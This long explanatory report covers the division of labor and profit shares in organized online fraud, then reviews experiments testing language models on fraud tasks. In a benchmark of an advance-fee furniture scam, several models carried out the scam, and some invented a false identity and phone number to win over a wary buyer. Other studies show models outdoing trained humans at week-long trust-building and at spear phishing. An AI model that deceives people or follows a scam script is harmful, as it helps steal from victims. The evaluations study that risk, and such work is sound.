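# How language models change the division of labor in organized online fraud

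## Who does what in an organized online fraud?

Organized online fraud is theft by deception in which a group works over the internet and divides the labor. Some members find victims, others talk to them, and others take the money or hide where it went. Still others make a living selling tools to the rest. The schemes are mostly old, such as false romances, false investments, and calls from people pretending to be from the bank or the police. The scale is newer, though nobody can measure it well. *Scam Centres* (2026), a policy brief from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research organization in Geneva, repeats an estimate that scammers stole more than US$1 trillion in 2024. Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ*, which accompanies a journalists' investigation of leaked call-center files, cites a former head of Interpol for a figure of about $500 billion a year.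 Many victims never report, and definitions of a scam differ, so "hundreds of billions" is about as precise as an estimate can be.

Much of the work in organized online fraud consists of writing or talking to people. Language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text in most major languages, so they may be able to take over some of these jobs. How much they help a fraud operation (any group that runs online scams with different people in different jobs, whether or not they share a building) depends a good deal on which jobs it still needs done. A chatbot helps an operation that has bank accounts ready but nobody who writes good German far more than one that has fifty fluent writers but no safe way to receive money.

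### From the contact list to the laundered money

Researchers know the inner workings of one long scam particularly well. A stranger contacts the victim, becomes a friend or sweetheart over several weeks, and then persuades the victim to invest through a fake cryptocurrency platform. The scam is commonly called pig butchering, a name that insults the victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) calls it romance baiting instead and divides it into Hook (first contact), Line (trust-building) and Sinker (extraction). The work begins well before the first message and continues after the last.

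To start, an operation needs phone numbers to write to, accounts to write from, and photographs for its fake personas, all of which outside sellers supply. Le Touz and Wòjcik, who study criminal infrastructure for the network-security company Infoblox, traced one such seller, which they call Penguin. It began by reselling stolen records on Chinese citizens and now also offers stolen social media accounts, bulk SIM cards, and sets of photographs, often taken from one real person's profile so that they match. They could not establish whether Penguin steals the account data or brokers it. A Malaysian trafficking victim from a compound in Myanmar told Gressel and colleagues that the boss bought phone numbers and identities from data brokers, and that the workers then used them to register accounts.

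Chat operators write to the victims. They are low-ranking staff, and many are captives. They send first messages in bulk, such as a text that looks like a wrong number or a casual opener on a dating app. Most of the skill lies in sorting the replies. In the first few conversations, the operator has to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team uses those answers to decide whether to continue. Operators drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep voicing doubts, because the next stage takes weeks of someone's attention.

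Chat operators also build the victim's trust. They write every day as an invented person, following a playbook and working to quotas. One survivor from Myawaddy, a Myanmar town on the Thai border, played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Most men would not ask many questions about that business, and it explained why she had her own money. If the character is supposed to be on holiday, a materials team can supply a beach photograph within moments. Video calls are rare, and operators rely on a stand-in or face-swapping software for them. Team leaders answer questions and report workers who do badly to what one insider called the punishment team.

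Once the relationship looks stable, the chat operator passes the account, without the victim knowing, to senior staff who carry out the extraction. They put the victim on the fake trading platform, let a small withdrawal go through to show that it works, press for larger deposits, and invent fees or frozen accounts when the victim asks for the money back. Gressel and colleagues attribute this handover to all 145 of their insiders in the main text of their paper, but their coding table counts 127 (88%) who described systematic handovers, which is the safer figure. One former chat operator had seen only the earlier stage and did not know how the theft worked. Insiders said senior staff handle extraction because it is short, requires improvising when a victim resists, and wastes weeks of other people's work if done clumsily.

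The trading platform usually comes from outside as well, although some operations build their own. It is a type of kit, a ready-made package such as a fake bank page or trading site that a supplier sells or rents to fraudsters. Le Touz and Wòjcik bought access to one from a seller called UWORK, whose software was also used by a group that US prosecutors accuse of stealing more than $13 million. The division of labor is built into the software. An administrator creates accounts for the first-level agents, who can do only basic things with their own victims. When a victim deposits more than a set amount, the program alerts the administrator and moves the money to an account the agent can't access, presumably so the agent can't keep it.

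The money then has to pass through accounts in other people's names. People whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on are called money mules. *A World of Deceit*, GI-TOC's survey of scam centers around the world (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), describes several kinds: students, pensioners and unemployed people who rent out an account for a small fee; people who do not understand what they have agreed to; and romance-scam victims whose own accounts the scammers go on to use. Where victims hand over cash or gold, couriers collect it. Professional launderers move the money further, and in Southeast Asia "gateway" companies connect them with the fraud operations for a fee. Some operations also keep launderers on staff, so laundering is split between employees and outside sellers more than any other step.

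### Counting heads in one division

The main evidence on how many people each stage takes is the interview study by Gressel and colleagues. Between 2022 and 2025 they spoke with 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held higher positions (team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists). They also interviewed five victims. They found interviewees through NGOs, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and accepted only those who were physically safe and well enough to talk. For safety, they took detailed notes instead of recording the interviews, then sorted the notes into themes. Two researchers coded a shared subset independently and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

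The staffing figure comes from a narrower part of that study, in which the researchers reconstructed one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. They used insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims sketched, and staffing data that human-resources personnel confirmed. In that division, 87% of the workers (roughly 260 people) wrote to victims to make first contact and build trust. The other 13% (roughly 40 people) did extraction, management, laundering and technology.

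That count is careful and much better than a guess, but it describes only one division. The paper's abstract generalizes it to 87% "of scam labor", which a single count can't support. Gressel and colleagues identified over 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and one site can host several companies. The proportion is plausible for other operations that run the same scam. For instance, an insider from a company of about 100 people said that newcomers all went to the "customer attracting" team after training. But the paper gives no head count for a second division.

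The figure has two further limits as a guide to what a machine could replace. The 13% covers jobs with little in common, so it is unclear from the figure how many of those 40 people talk to victims and how many look after servers or move money. The count also includes only people inside the division, leaving out whoever sold it phone numbers or lent it a bank account. Chat work therefore makes up less than 87% of all the labor behind the scam, but nobody knows how much less.

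### Compounds, offices, prisons and scattered cells

The division in Myanmar belonged to a scam compound, the most notorious type of scam center. A compound is a guarded site, mostly in Southeast Asia, where many fraud operations work, often with trafficked staff. The compound and the operations inside it are separate businesses. KK Park, near Myawaddy, held about 30,000 people in November 2024, though little of it still stood by January 2026. Amerhauser and Goodwin describe six zones there, each under its own management company, with individual syndicates leasing or buying space inside them. They put the number of people trafficked into scam operations in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos at more than 300,000, but stress that others work there willingly. Holding workers captive takes people to lure them, smuggle them over a border, guard the gates and keep the local authorities friendly, jobs that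 a group doesn't need if its members can go home at night.

Commercial offices that run investment fraud with paid staff divide the work at a different point. The leaked files behind the Scam Empire investigation cover two call-center groups, one with about 85 employees in Tbilisi, Georgia, and another with at least 480 in offices in Israel, Bulgaria, Ukraine, Spain and Cyprus. Together they took at least $275 million from about 32,000 people. Qurium's *The Milking*, an account of these offices, describes junior "conversion" agents who help a new customer register, check documents and make a first deposit of about $250. A "retention" agent calls the next day and stays in contact with the victim, often for six months or more, acting as a friend and adviser while taking their money. A senior colleague, the "whisperer", listens in on new retention agents' calls and tells them what to say. If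 a victim balks, someone more senior steps in, and a "recovery" team may later pose as a regulator or lawyer who can get the money back for a fee.

In the compound, juniors maintain the long friendship with the target and seniors take the money. In the call center, juniors only make the first contact, and another person both befriends the target and takes the money. The 87/13 split is therefore unlikely to apply to the call centers, and Qurium gives no head count by department that would show their split. The call centers also employ people the Myanmar map includes in its smaller group: clerks who book deposits, agents who distribute the list of targets, and ordinary finance and IT staff.

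Smaller premises are common too. Amerhauser and Goodwin report offices in Türkiye where 20 to 50 people work in shifts around the clock, and groups of 30 to 40 in Brazil that rent an office for only a few weeks at a time. In Nigeria, a "chairman" may pay the rent, feed the workers and decide what type of fraud each should pursue. Some houses run more like cooperatives, with everyone working for themselves and sharing the rent.

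Organized fraud can require little equipment. In Colombian prisons, inmates use mobile phones and social media. One or two guards coordinate a typical unit, an inmate called the *pluma* runs it day to day, and up to six prisoners make the calls. Although guards control nearly everything about prison life, interviewees said inmates join voluntarily, for the money. Outside the prison, mules and collectors move the proceeds. When the scheme is a fake extortion threat, a lookout also watches the victim's home or business to make the threat credible. The inmates' languages limit whom they can reach.

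At the other extreme, a large operation may have no center. Nigerian confraternities in South Africa, the largest of which is Black Axe, work in cells of up to about six people in houses, hotel rooms and apartments. For the wider network, one member handles the technical infrastructure and fake documents, another runs the social media personas, and another looks after the scripts, which they share at seminars. Paid local associates open the bank accounts. Raiding one house therefore removes at most about six people, and the rest of the network keeps working.

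Amerhauser and Goodwin based their survey on ten commissioned case studies and interviews in 2025, in places that already had a reputation for scams. The survey is good evidence that all these forms exist, but it can't be used to estimate what share of the world's fraud each accounts for.

### Buying from strangers

None of these groups makes everything it uses. Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of tools, data and labor that let a buyer commit a crime without building the parts. The photo sets and kits in the romance scam are examples. Some sellers bundle many parts together. Le Touz and Wòjcik found a package from about $2,500 that included a trading website, a mobile app, a company in a tax haven and registration with a financial regulator. The buyer still needs someone to talk to the victims and a way to receive the money.

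An affiliate is an independent partner who brings in victims or customers and earns a share or a fee for each. OCCRP's *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* reports that the affiliates in the Scam Empire case were marketers who ran fake news articles and celebrity endorsements, collected the details of people who responded, and earned money for each one who went on to make a deposit. About one in 14 did, according to the leaked files. Because affiliates are paid only for depositors, they bear the cost of the other thirteen, and the call center needs no advertising department. The trade also has its own social events. Qurium (2025) found that several suppliers of the larger call-center group had sponsored parties alongside online-marketing conferences in Bangkok, Barcelona and Dubai.

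Outsiders can also handle the payments. The call centers hired what they called payment service providers. OCCRP's *Huge Ecosystem of Unregulated Payment Providers Helps Scammers Collect Victims' Money* describes how these providers used shell companies, proxy account holders and sham paperwork to receive victims' money through major commercial banks. Most of these providers had no license and did not seem to correspond to any real legal entity.

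Guarantee marketplaces exist because a cheated buyer of criminal services cannot go to court. They are online markets, often on the messaging app Telegram, that hold the buyer's payment in escrow until the seller delivers. Each typically carries hundreds to thousands of vendors, according to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026). Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) describes one vendor, Tajin Group, which sells money laundering services and phishing (fake messages and pages that collect passwords and card details). Tajin worked on Dabai Guarantee until April 2026, then closed its shop there before opening one on Xinbi Guarantee, because the marketplaces allow a vendor to trade on only one of them at a time. Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*,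 reports that Xinbi had processed at least $24 billion since 2022 when the US government sanctioned it in September 2026, though that total covers all business on the platform, not only fraud.

Amerhauser and Goodwin conclude from this abundance of suppliers that the barriers to entry are low, and that a newcomer needs only a worker, an internet connection and an intent to deceive. That seems right for starting a scam, but their own cases suggest that making it profitable and then expanding it is harder. The Colombian callers depend on guards, the South African cells on a brotherhood that vouches for its members, and the big compounds on politicians or soldiers. The skill barrier, meaning what a newcomer needs before fraud becomes profitable, therefore includes contacts and trust as well as knowledge and language.

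The jobs differ greatly in which of these they require. In the table, "trust" means other criminals' confidence that a person will do what they promised and not run off with the money. Winning over the victim counts as "persuasion".

| Role | What the work needs | Who usually fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of data, accounts and photos | Access to stolen data; trust | Outside seller |
| Affiliate | Language, persuasion, skill at online advertising | Independent marketer |
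| Chat operator (first contact and trust-building) | Written language, persuasion, long hours | Low-ranking staff, often trafficked in Southeast Asian compounds |
| Video stand-in | Physical presence on camera, or face-swapping software | Staff |
| Extraction specialist | Language, persuasion, improvisation; trust | Senior staff; in call centers, the retention agent |
| Team leader or manager | Trust; physical presence in compounds and prisons | Senior or promoted staff; in Colombian prisons, an inmate under the guards |
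| Kit developer | Coding; trust | Outside seller, sometimes an in-house team |
| Supplier of companies and papers | Documents, and people willing to lend their names | Outside seller |
| Money mule | Documents: a real identity and a bank account | Outsider who lends an account, knowingly or not; sometimes an earlier victim |
| Courier | Physical presence near the victim; trust | Local associate |
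| Launderer or payment provider | Trust, documents, knowledge of banking | Outside specialist, sometimes staff |
| Marketplace operator | Trust from buyers and sellers alike | Outside business |
| Recruiter, guard or protector | Physical presence, local contacts, sometimes public office | Smugglers, security firms, armed groups, corrupt officials |

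## Who gets the money, and what does that show about scarce roles?

People who can do hard-to-fill jobs in a fraud operation can demand more money, so the split of the proceeds is a rough guide to which roles are scarce. The guide is rough because a share also has to cover expenses and risk, and because some people earn a large share by doing several jobs. Reliable figures are rare, and most come from disputes between criminals, files leaked by insiders, or payments recorded on a public blockchain.

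### Leaked ledgers and listed prices

The most complete accounts come from online sales of prescription drugs, which were not quite fraud because customers usually received their pills, and many reordered. Around 2010, a feud between the owners of rival Russian programs selling these drugs led to both sides' records becoming public. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) uses the records to study three programs, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, which had more than $170 million in sales between them. The researchers had placed test orders with all three programs for earlier studies and found every order in the leaked data, which is good evidence that the records are genuine.

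Each program ran the websites, took the payments and arranged delivery. Affiliates brought in customers through spam email or manipulated search results and earned a commission on every sale. Commissions ranged from 15% to 45%, with most between 30% and 40%. For RX-Promotion, the researchers also had balance sheets for March to September 2010. Out of $7.8 million in revenue, affiliates received 38.1%, drug suppliers and shippers 17.6%, and payment processors 13.2%. Overheads and smaller costs took another 14.7%, which left the owners with 16.3%.

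Affiliates as a group earned more than twice as much as the owners, but most earned very little. The median was $428 a year at RX-Promotion and $292 at GlavMed, while the top five affiliates each made over $1 million in twelve months. Across the three programs, the top 10% of affiliates brought in 75–90% of the revenue. So the programs could replace almost any affiliate except the few who delivered customers in bulk. Those few generally had the highest commission rates, and the researchers saw some of them push their rates up by threatening to leave. They could leave easily because a spam network can advertise one pharmacy as well as another.

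Advertised commissions are a poor guide to actual ones. *Traffic Monetization* (Levchenko, 2018), a lecture by one of the *PharmaLeaks* researchers, showed programs trying to attract affiliates with "up to 60%" commission, free hosting, contests and parties. No rate in the leaked ledgers was higher than 45%.

Other operations pay affiliates a fixed sum per victim and list their prices openly. In *Partnërka in Crime*, Le Pochat, Ballard and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 450,000 deceptive offers from 23 sites where affiliates look for something to promote, between March 2020 and September 2024. (*Partnërka* is Russian slang for an affiliate program.) The median payout across all offers was $2.60. An affiliate typically received $0.50 per app install, $2 for a set of contact details, and $165.70 for a person who made a deposit. Offers with "casino" in the title had a median payout of $87.50,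 and those with "Bitcoin" $582.50. Since victims usually start with $250, a fake trading platform may pay the affiliate more than it has taken from the victim so far, which makes sense only if it expects to take far more later.

These payouts are list prices. Le Pochat and colleagues could not see which offers affiliates worked on or how much those affiliates spent on advertising, so we can't use them to calculate profits.

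The actual payments recorded in the Scam Empire files are higher. Qurium found that the larger call-center group paid affiliates roughly $1,000 for each person who made a first deposit, and more for people from some countries, such as $1,350 for a Canadian and $1,250 for a Spaniard. It estimates that affiliates received at least 10% of what the scammers took. This is roughly consistent with Qurium's FAQ, which says the group received over $247 million from nearly 27,000 people in four years, or about $9,100 each; $1,000 is 11% of that. But Qurium also reports at least $11 million in payments to affiliates over twelve months, which would be nearer 18% of the group's average takings of about $62 million a year, so 10% is best treated as a minimum.

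### Renting out the tool and moving the money

Wallet drainers divide the money very differently. A drainer is a kit that empties a cryptocurrency wallet once the owner approves a disguised transaction. The operator builds and maintains the kit, and affiliates set up the fake sites and lure people to them. A program on the blockchain then splits the stolen funds automatically, so researchers can read the split from public records.

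BlockSec's *Inside Ethereum's Shadow Economy* (2025) summarizes a study by Bowen He and colleagues, who started from known phishing addresses and followed the profit-sharing payments to find more. They traced $135 million stolen from 76,582 victims between March 2023 and April 2025. The most common split was 20% to the operator and 80% to the affiliate. In total, operators received $23.1 million (17%) and affiliates $111.9 million (83%). But there were only 56 operator accounts and 6,087 affiliate accounts, so the average was about $412,000 per operator account and $18,000 per affiliate account. One person can hold several accounts, so these are not individual incomes, but the gap is large enough that operators probably still made much more each.

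Classiscam, a fraud that runs on Telegram, has a similar structure. In its usual form, a fake buyer contacts someone selling an item on a classified-ad site and sends them to a page that steals their card details. Group-IB, a cybersecurity company, infiltrated 393 of these groups, which had more than 38,000 participants and earned $64.5 million between early 2020 and mid-2023. The administrators keep 20–30% and the "workers" who deceive the victims get the rest. The developers usually sell the software for a fixed fee instead of taking a share. If administrators kept a quarter, they averaged about $41,000 per group over the period, and the workers about $1,300 each.

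The ransomware group LockBit, whose software locked victims' files until they paid, split ransoms in the same proportions as the drainers. According to the 2024 US indictment of its alleged developer, he typically received 20% of each ransom and the affiliate who carried out the attack kept 80%.

A newer program offers affiliates nearly as much. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes Gambler Panel, a Russian-language operation that supplies fake casino sites and promises affiliates "up to 70 percent" of the profits. The program claims more than 20,000 affiliates, though its Telegram channel, which new affiliates must go through, had around 2,500 active users. The only firm figure is a minimum payment to affiliates of $10 for each victim who makes a "verification deposit", typically around $100. Given the pharmacy programs' record, 70% is more likely a maximum than an average.

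| Business and period | What the affiliate or worker does | Their share | Operator's share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online pharmacies, 2007–2010 | Advertises | Mostly 30–40% | 16% after costs, in one program | Leaked ledgers (McCoy and colleagues) |
| Investment call centers, 2021–2024 | Advertises and passes on contact details | At least 10% | Unknown | Leaked payment records (Qurium) |
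| Wallet drainers, 2023–2025 | Finds and deceives the victim | 83% | 17% | Blockchain records (BlockSec) |
| Classified-ad scams, 2020–2023 | Finds and deceives the victim | 70–80% | 20–30% | Infiltrated Telegram groups (Group-IB) |
| Fake casinos, 2025 | Brings in players | "Up to" 70% of profits | Unknown | The program's own advertising (KrebsOnSecurity) |

The people who move the money charge a fee that varies less. In the call-center files, OCCRP found that payment providers charged 10–17%, while PayPal charges 5% for international transfers. One provider, which the scammers called Britain Local, took 13% and earned at least $650,000 between September 2023 and May 2024. That implies it handled about $5 million. More than a decade earlier, the pharmacies' processors charged 7–12%, but they also held back another 10% of the proceeds for up to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. The operators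 of GlavMed and SpamIt planned for the possibility that they would never get that money.

None of these records shows what individual money mules earn, and none comes from a scam compound, so they include no commission rate for chat operators to compare with the others. Call-center staff received salaries and performance bonuses, but Qurium does not report the rates.

### What a large share pays for

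Economists would start with what each side could earn elsewhere. Suppose a theft brings in *V*. The affiliate could have earned *a* by taking the same victim to a rival program, and the tool owner could have earned *o* by working with the next-best affiliate. Neither will accept less than that, so they bargain only over the remainder, *V* − *a* − *o*. If the affiliate wins a fraction *b* of it, the affiliate gets *a* + *b*(*V* − *a* − *o*) in total. As an invented example, if *V* is $10,000, *a* is $7,000, *o* is $1,000 and they split the remainder equally, the affiliate gets $8,000 and the tool owner $2,000, which matches the usual 80/20 drainer split.

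On this account, someone gets a large share only if they are hard to replace and could take other work. A trafficked chat operator can't take another job, so *a* is close to zero however good they are at the work. Their low pay is therefore not evidence that the work is easy to replace.

McCoy and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the commission reflects the substantial risk affiliates take on. Group-IB likewise notes that Classiscam's workers carry the frontline risk while the administrators stay back. This must be part of it, but one detail from RX-Promotion points the other way. The program sold controlled drugs such as oxycodone, which carry heavier criminal penalties, and it paid affiliates *less* for selling them, typically 30% where they would have received 40% on Viagra. If commissions were mainly compensation for legal risk, you would expect the reverse. GlavMed and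 SpamIt didn't sell these drugs, so an affiliate whose customers wanted them had fewer places to go, and the bargaining account predicts a lower rate. (The drugs may also have cost the program more to sell, so I wouldn't rest the whole case on this.)

Operators might also overpay their partners to stop them from cheating. If so, the affiliate's share should be smaller where cheating is difficult. In a wallet drainer, the software divides the money during the theft, so neither side can hide any. In Classiscam, the administrators' system collects the money and distributes it afterward, so the workers have to trust the administrators. Payouts are also delayed in Telekopye, another Telegram kit for classified-ad scams. WeLiveSecurity's *Telekopye hunting mammoths using Telegram bot* reports that Telekopye workers usually receive their share in cryptocurrency. Yet the workers' share is about the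 same in drainers and Classiscam. Mistrust seems to determine who holds the money first but to have little effect on the size of each share. The trading-site software that Le Touz and Wòjcik examined fits this pattern, since operators use it to move large deposits out of junior agents' reach instead of paying the agents extra to be honest. Launderers may be an exception, since they hold the whole sum and part of their fee could be payment for not disappearing with it.

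Competition among operators explains more, and it is part of the bargaining account. An affiliate can demand 80% when many operators offer roughly the same tool. Security Boulevard's *From Simple Beginnings, 'Classiscam' Fraud Campaigns Go Global* (2023) reports that the number of Classiscam groups rose from two in early 2020 to 1,298 by late 2022, and that a jump in bots for rent let workers try running their own groups. Drainer operators court affiliates with bonuses and with better support for those whose profits pass $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million. Three drainer brands accounted for 94% of the proceeds, but their operators kept only about a fifth, presumably because affiliates could move between them.

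Group-IB says that a Classiscam worker needs no technical skill and can start within minutes of joining. A LockBit affiliate had to break into an organization's network. Both kept 70–80% of the proceeds, so that share can't be a measure of how rare their skills were. It probably reflects how little it costs to supply one more person with the tool. Differences in pay within a single trade, such as the higher rates that pharmacies paid their best affiliates, are better evidence of scarcity.

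An operation can also badly need a role that receives a small share of the money. RX-Promotion lost its card processing for controlled drugs in May 2010, after a complaint from Visa, and took until August to replace it. It lost money in at least one month of that period. Processors received only about a third as much as affiliates, but no single affiliate's departure is known to have done as much damage. This is one reason to consider payments as a point of intervention.

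### Dividing $10,000

In a hypothetical $10,000 theft, an affiliate rents a kit, finds the victim and employs chat staff to run the conversation. No single source covers all these roles, so the rates come from different trades. The launderer takes 13%, Britain Local's rate, which leaves $8,700. The tool owner keeps 20% of that, or $1,740, as in a typical drainer. The affiliate gets the other $6,960 and pays the chat staff out of it. The $1,000 for chat staff in the table is an assumption, and a different figure would change only the affiliate's line.

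When a language model does the persuading, the split of the money depends on who controls the model, leaving aside what it costs to run. If the tool owner builds it into the kit and handles the conversations, the affiliate only has to supply the victim, like the call centers' marketers, who get about $1,000. If the affiliate runs the model instead, perhaps an open-weight one that anyone can download, the affiliate keeps the money that would have gone to chat staff, and the tool owner gains nothing.

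| Who gets what from $10,000 | People do the persuading | Tool owner runs the model | Affiliate runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderer | $1,300 | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Tool owner | $1,740 | $7,700 | $1,740 |
| Affiliate | $5,960 | $1,000 | $6,960 |
| Chat staff | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

The model columns show extreme cases. The tool owner can keep $7,700 only if rival kits lack a comparable model. Once they all have one, the sellers will undercut each other, as they seem to now. The affiliate's $1,000 may be too low, because a model that persuades more people to deposit makes each contact worth more to the operator. An affiliate who runs the model may not keep the gain for long. Other affiliates can get the same model and pursue the same victims, which would raise the price of whatever remains scarce, such as working advertising accounts or good contact lists. The launderer's $1,300 is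 the same in every column because a model that persuades the victim doesn't supply a bank account.

### Have the shares started to move?

If models are making persuasion cheap, the bargaining account predicts that affiliates who do the persuading will get a smaller share, that operators will take the work in-house, and that launderers will hold or raise their fees. The share going to affiliates who only supply contacts could rise or fall.

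There is no sign so far that affiliates' shares are falling. BlockSec's *Understanding Profit Sharing in the Inferno Drainer* (2024) put the drainer operators' usual cut at 20% or 30%. The study published in 2025 found that 20% was the most common cut and the average was 17%, so the affiliates' share had, if anything, grown. For Classiscam, Group-IB now gives the same split that Security Affairs' *Classiscam expands to Europe* reported when Group-IB knew of only about 40 groups, although the company may be repeating its old figure. Gambler Panel was still promising affiliates up to 70% in August 2025.

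None of this is a good test, however, because the drainer data end in April 2025, none of the figures is from 2026, and in all these scams a convincing web page does much of the persuading that takes a long conversation in romance baiting. Payouts for investment-scam deposits would be more informative. Le Pochat and colleagues pooled all their years into one median per type of offer, so their paper can't show a trend. But they were still collecting listings when they published it, and the same data could show whether the price of a Bitcoin depositor has risen or fallen.

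The call centers show what in-house work looks like, but they adopted it with human staff. Classiscam is a more useful precedent because bots had completely replaced the manual making of fake pages by 2022–2023, yet the reported split of the money did not change. Shares in these trades may be conventions that change slowly even when the work changes a lot. Le Touz and Wòjcik found that Penguin, which supplies stolen accounts and photo sets, also advertises a product called "SCRM AI" for managing contact with victims. They could not tell how much AI it contains, and its name is not evidence of who ends up with the money.

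Launderers' fees rose, as predicted, from 7–12% at the pharmacies to 10–17% at the call centers. But the pharmacies' processors handled payments for goods that mostly arrived, while the call centers' providers disguised theft, and that difference alone could explain the higher fees. The call-center records also stop in early 2025, too soon to show what launderers charge an operation that uses machines as chat staff.

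## Which fraud tasks can language models do in experiments?

Ethics boards don't let researchers steal from volunteers, so every experiment on model-run fraud ends with a harmless substitute for the theft, such as a click or the installation of a free app. How much we can learn about fraud depends on how closely the substitute resembles handing over savings. Researchers have also concentrated on writing and talking tasks, which are the easiest to stage.

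### A week of chatting with a stranger

The most relevant experiment tested trust-building, which together with first contact occupied 87% of the staff in the Myanmar division. Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The researchers said that both partners were people, but one was a program built on two commercial language models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mainly summarized earlier days so the program could refer back to them. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the chats stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

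Twenty-two people finished the week and filled in standard questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. Overall they trusted the model more (p = 0.007, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up about seven times in a thousand if people trusted both partners equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and for how connected they felt. The model also scored higher on reliability and on a scale for online relationships, but those gaps could be chance (p = 0.076 and p = 0.085). Volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the model, and one called its company "almost addictive".

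The compliance result is less certain. Of the 22 volunteers, 46% installed the app that the model recommended and 18% installed the one that the human recommended, or about ten people against four. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value alongside it, and they don't report there how many volunteers complied with both partners. That number matters because every volunteer had both partners, so only those who complied with one and not the other are evidence of a difference. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the model, then six people complied only with the model and none only with the human, and an exact test gives p = 0.03. If one of those four didn't comply with the model, the count becomes seven to one and p rises to 0.07.

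The two requests were also for different apps, a puzzle app from the human partner and a productivity app from the model, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Swapping the apps for half of the volunteers would have controlled for this.

The experiment compared the model with human partners from the same university, who had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and, in the compounds, face the threat of punishment. But a chat operator in a compound may handle dozens of conversations at once, so a real victim may get less attention than these volunteers got from their human partner. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can outdo a briefly trained amateur over one week, but it doesn't show how a model would compare with an experienced chat operator.

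The experiment left out several parts of a real scam. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, so nobody had to win their attention, the stage at which a real operation loses most of its targets. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, citing reasons such as lack of time, but those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed chatting. The conversations also lasted only seven days, while a real scam can last for months. The program sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice. People accepted its excuses, but such mistakes would add up over three months.

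When the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Guessing would have given about 11. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know there is something to find. Their explanation is plausible because several volunteers had voiced the suspicion during the week and then dropped it. The result also suggests that a victim may already have noticed enough to work out the truth if a friend raises the possibility.

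Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models. Newer models are probably more persuasive in general, and Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) covers research that suggests this, but winning an argument is a different task from keeping up a friendship.

### A complete scam with a model as the victim

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a benchmark by a researcher at the security company F-Secure, tests current models on a small, fast scam from buy-and-sell sites. The seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance ($70, or $35 now and $35 later), and never delivers. Ten models played the seller, and each had 30 conversations with each of four kinds of buyer, from credulous to guarded, for a total of 1,200. The seller's instructions were ordinary and did not try to get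 around safeguards.

The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). One model declined in all 120 of its conversations, and another stopped to warn the buyer in nearly half of its conversations. When the seller went along with the task, the buyer paid 73% of the time, usually by the third exchange. All but five conversations reached a clear outcome. Squire checked the automatic labels against a human coder, who agreed on 92% of outcomes before she refined the rules. A second coder then agreed with the first on all 30 conversations they both labeled.

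The same model played both the buyer and the seller in each conversation, so the 61% isn't an estimate of how many people would pay, and there's no way to tell whether a high payment rate reflects a skilled seller or a gullible buyer. The instructions also nearly determined some of the results. Squire told the "cautious" buyer to relax if the seller offered, for example, to split the payment, and told the seller to offer a split if the buyer hesitated. This buyer paid in 92% of the conversations where the seller went along with the scam, slightly more often than the credulous one. Model buyers can also behave in ways that people wouldn't. When Muse, playing the seller, broke off to warn the buyer about the scam, the Muse buyer sometimes dismissed the warning as an attempt to tamper with its instructions.

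The benchmark is much better evidence that models will carry out the script coherently from greeting to payment, and Squire presents it as a test of willingness rather than skill. OpenAI's MakeMePay, an older test of skill, has one model play a con artist and another play a person who has just received $100. MakeMePay has the same weakness because its victim is also a model.

The most useful result comes from the guarded buyer, who refused to send money to a stranger without some sign of who the seller was, and paid in only 21% of the conversations that the seller went along with. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly gave way and agreed to payment on delivery. Others held to their terms until the buyer left. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM made up an identity for the seller, and the guarded buyer paid them in 19, 15 and 12 of 30 conversations. Kimi gave a false phone number 16 times and received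 the money every time. Here the models adapted to an objection that their instructions had not prepared them for. But the buyer could not call the number, as a suspicious person might, because the simulation allowed no phone calls.

### One email, one click

Neither study tests first contact with real strangers. The nearest evidence comes from phishing, because researchers can send emails to real inboxes and count who clicks. The first message in romance baiting has to get a reply rather than a click, and none of the experiments here covers wrong-number texts or dating-app openers.

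The best-known result comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to the recipient. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Of those who received an ordinary spam email, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, and also 54% for emails that a program researched and wrote by itself, mostly using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was 56% when a person could correct the program's work.

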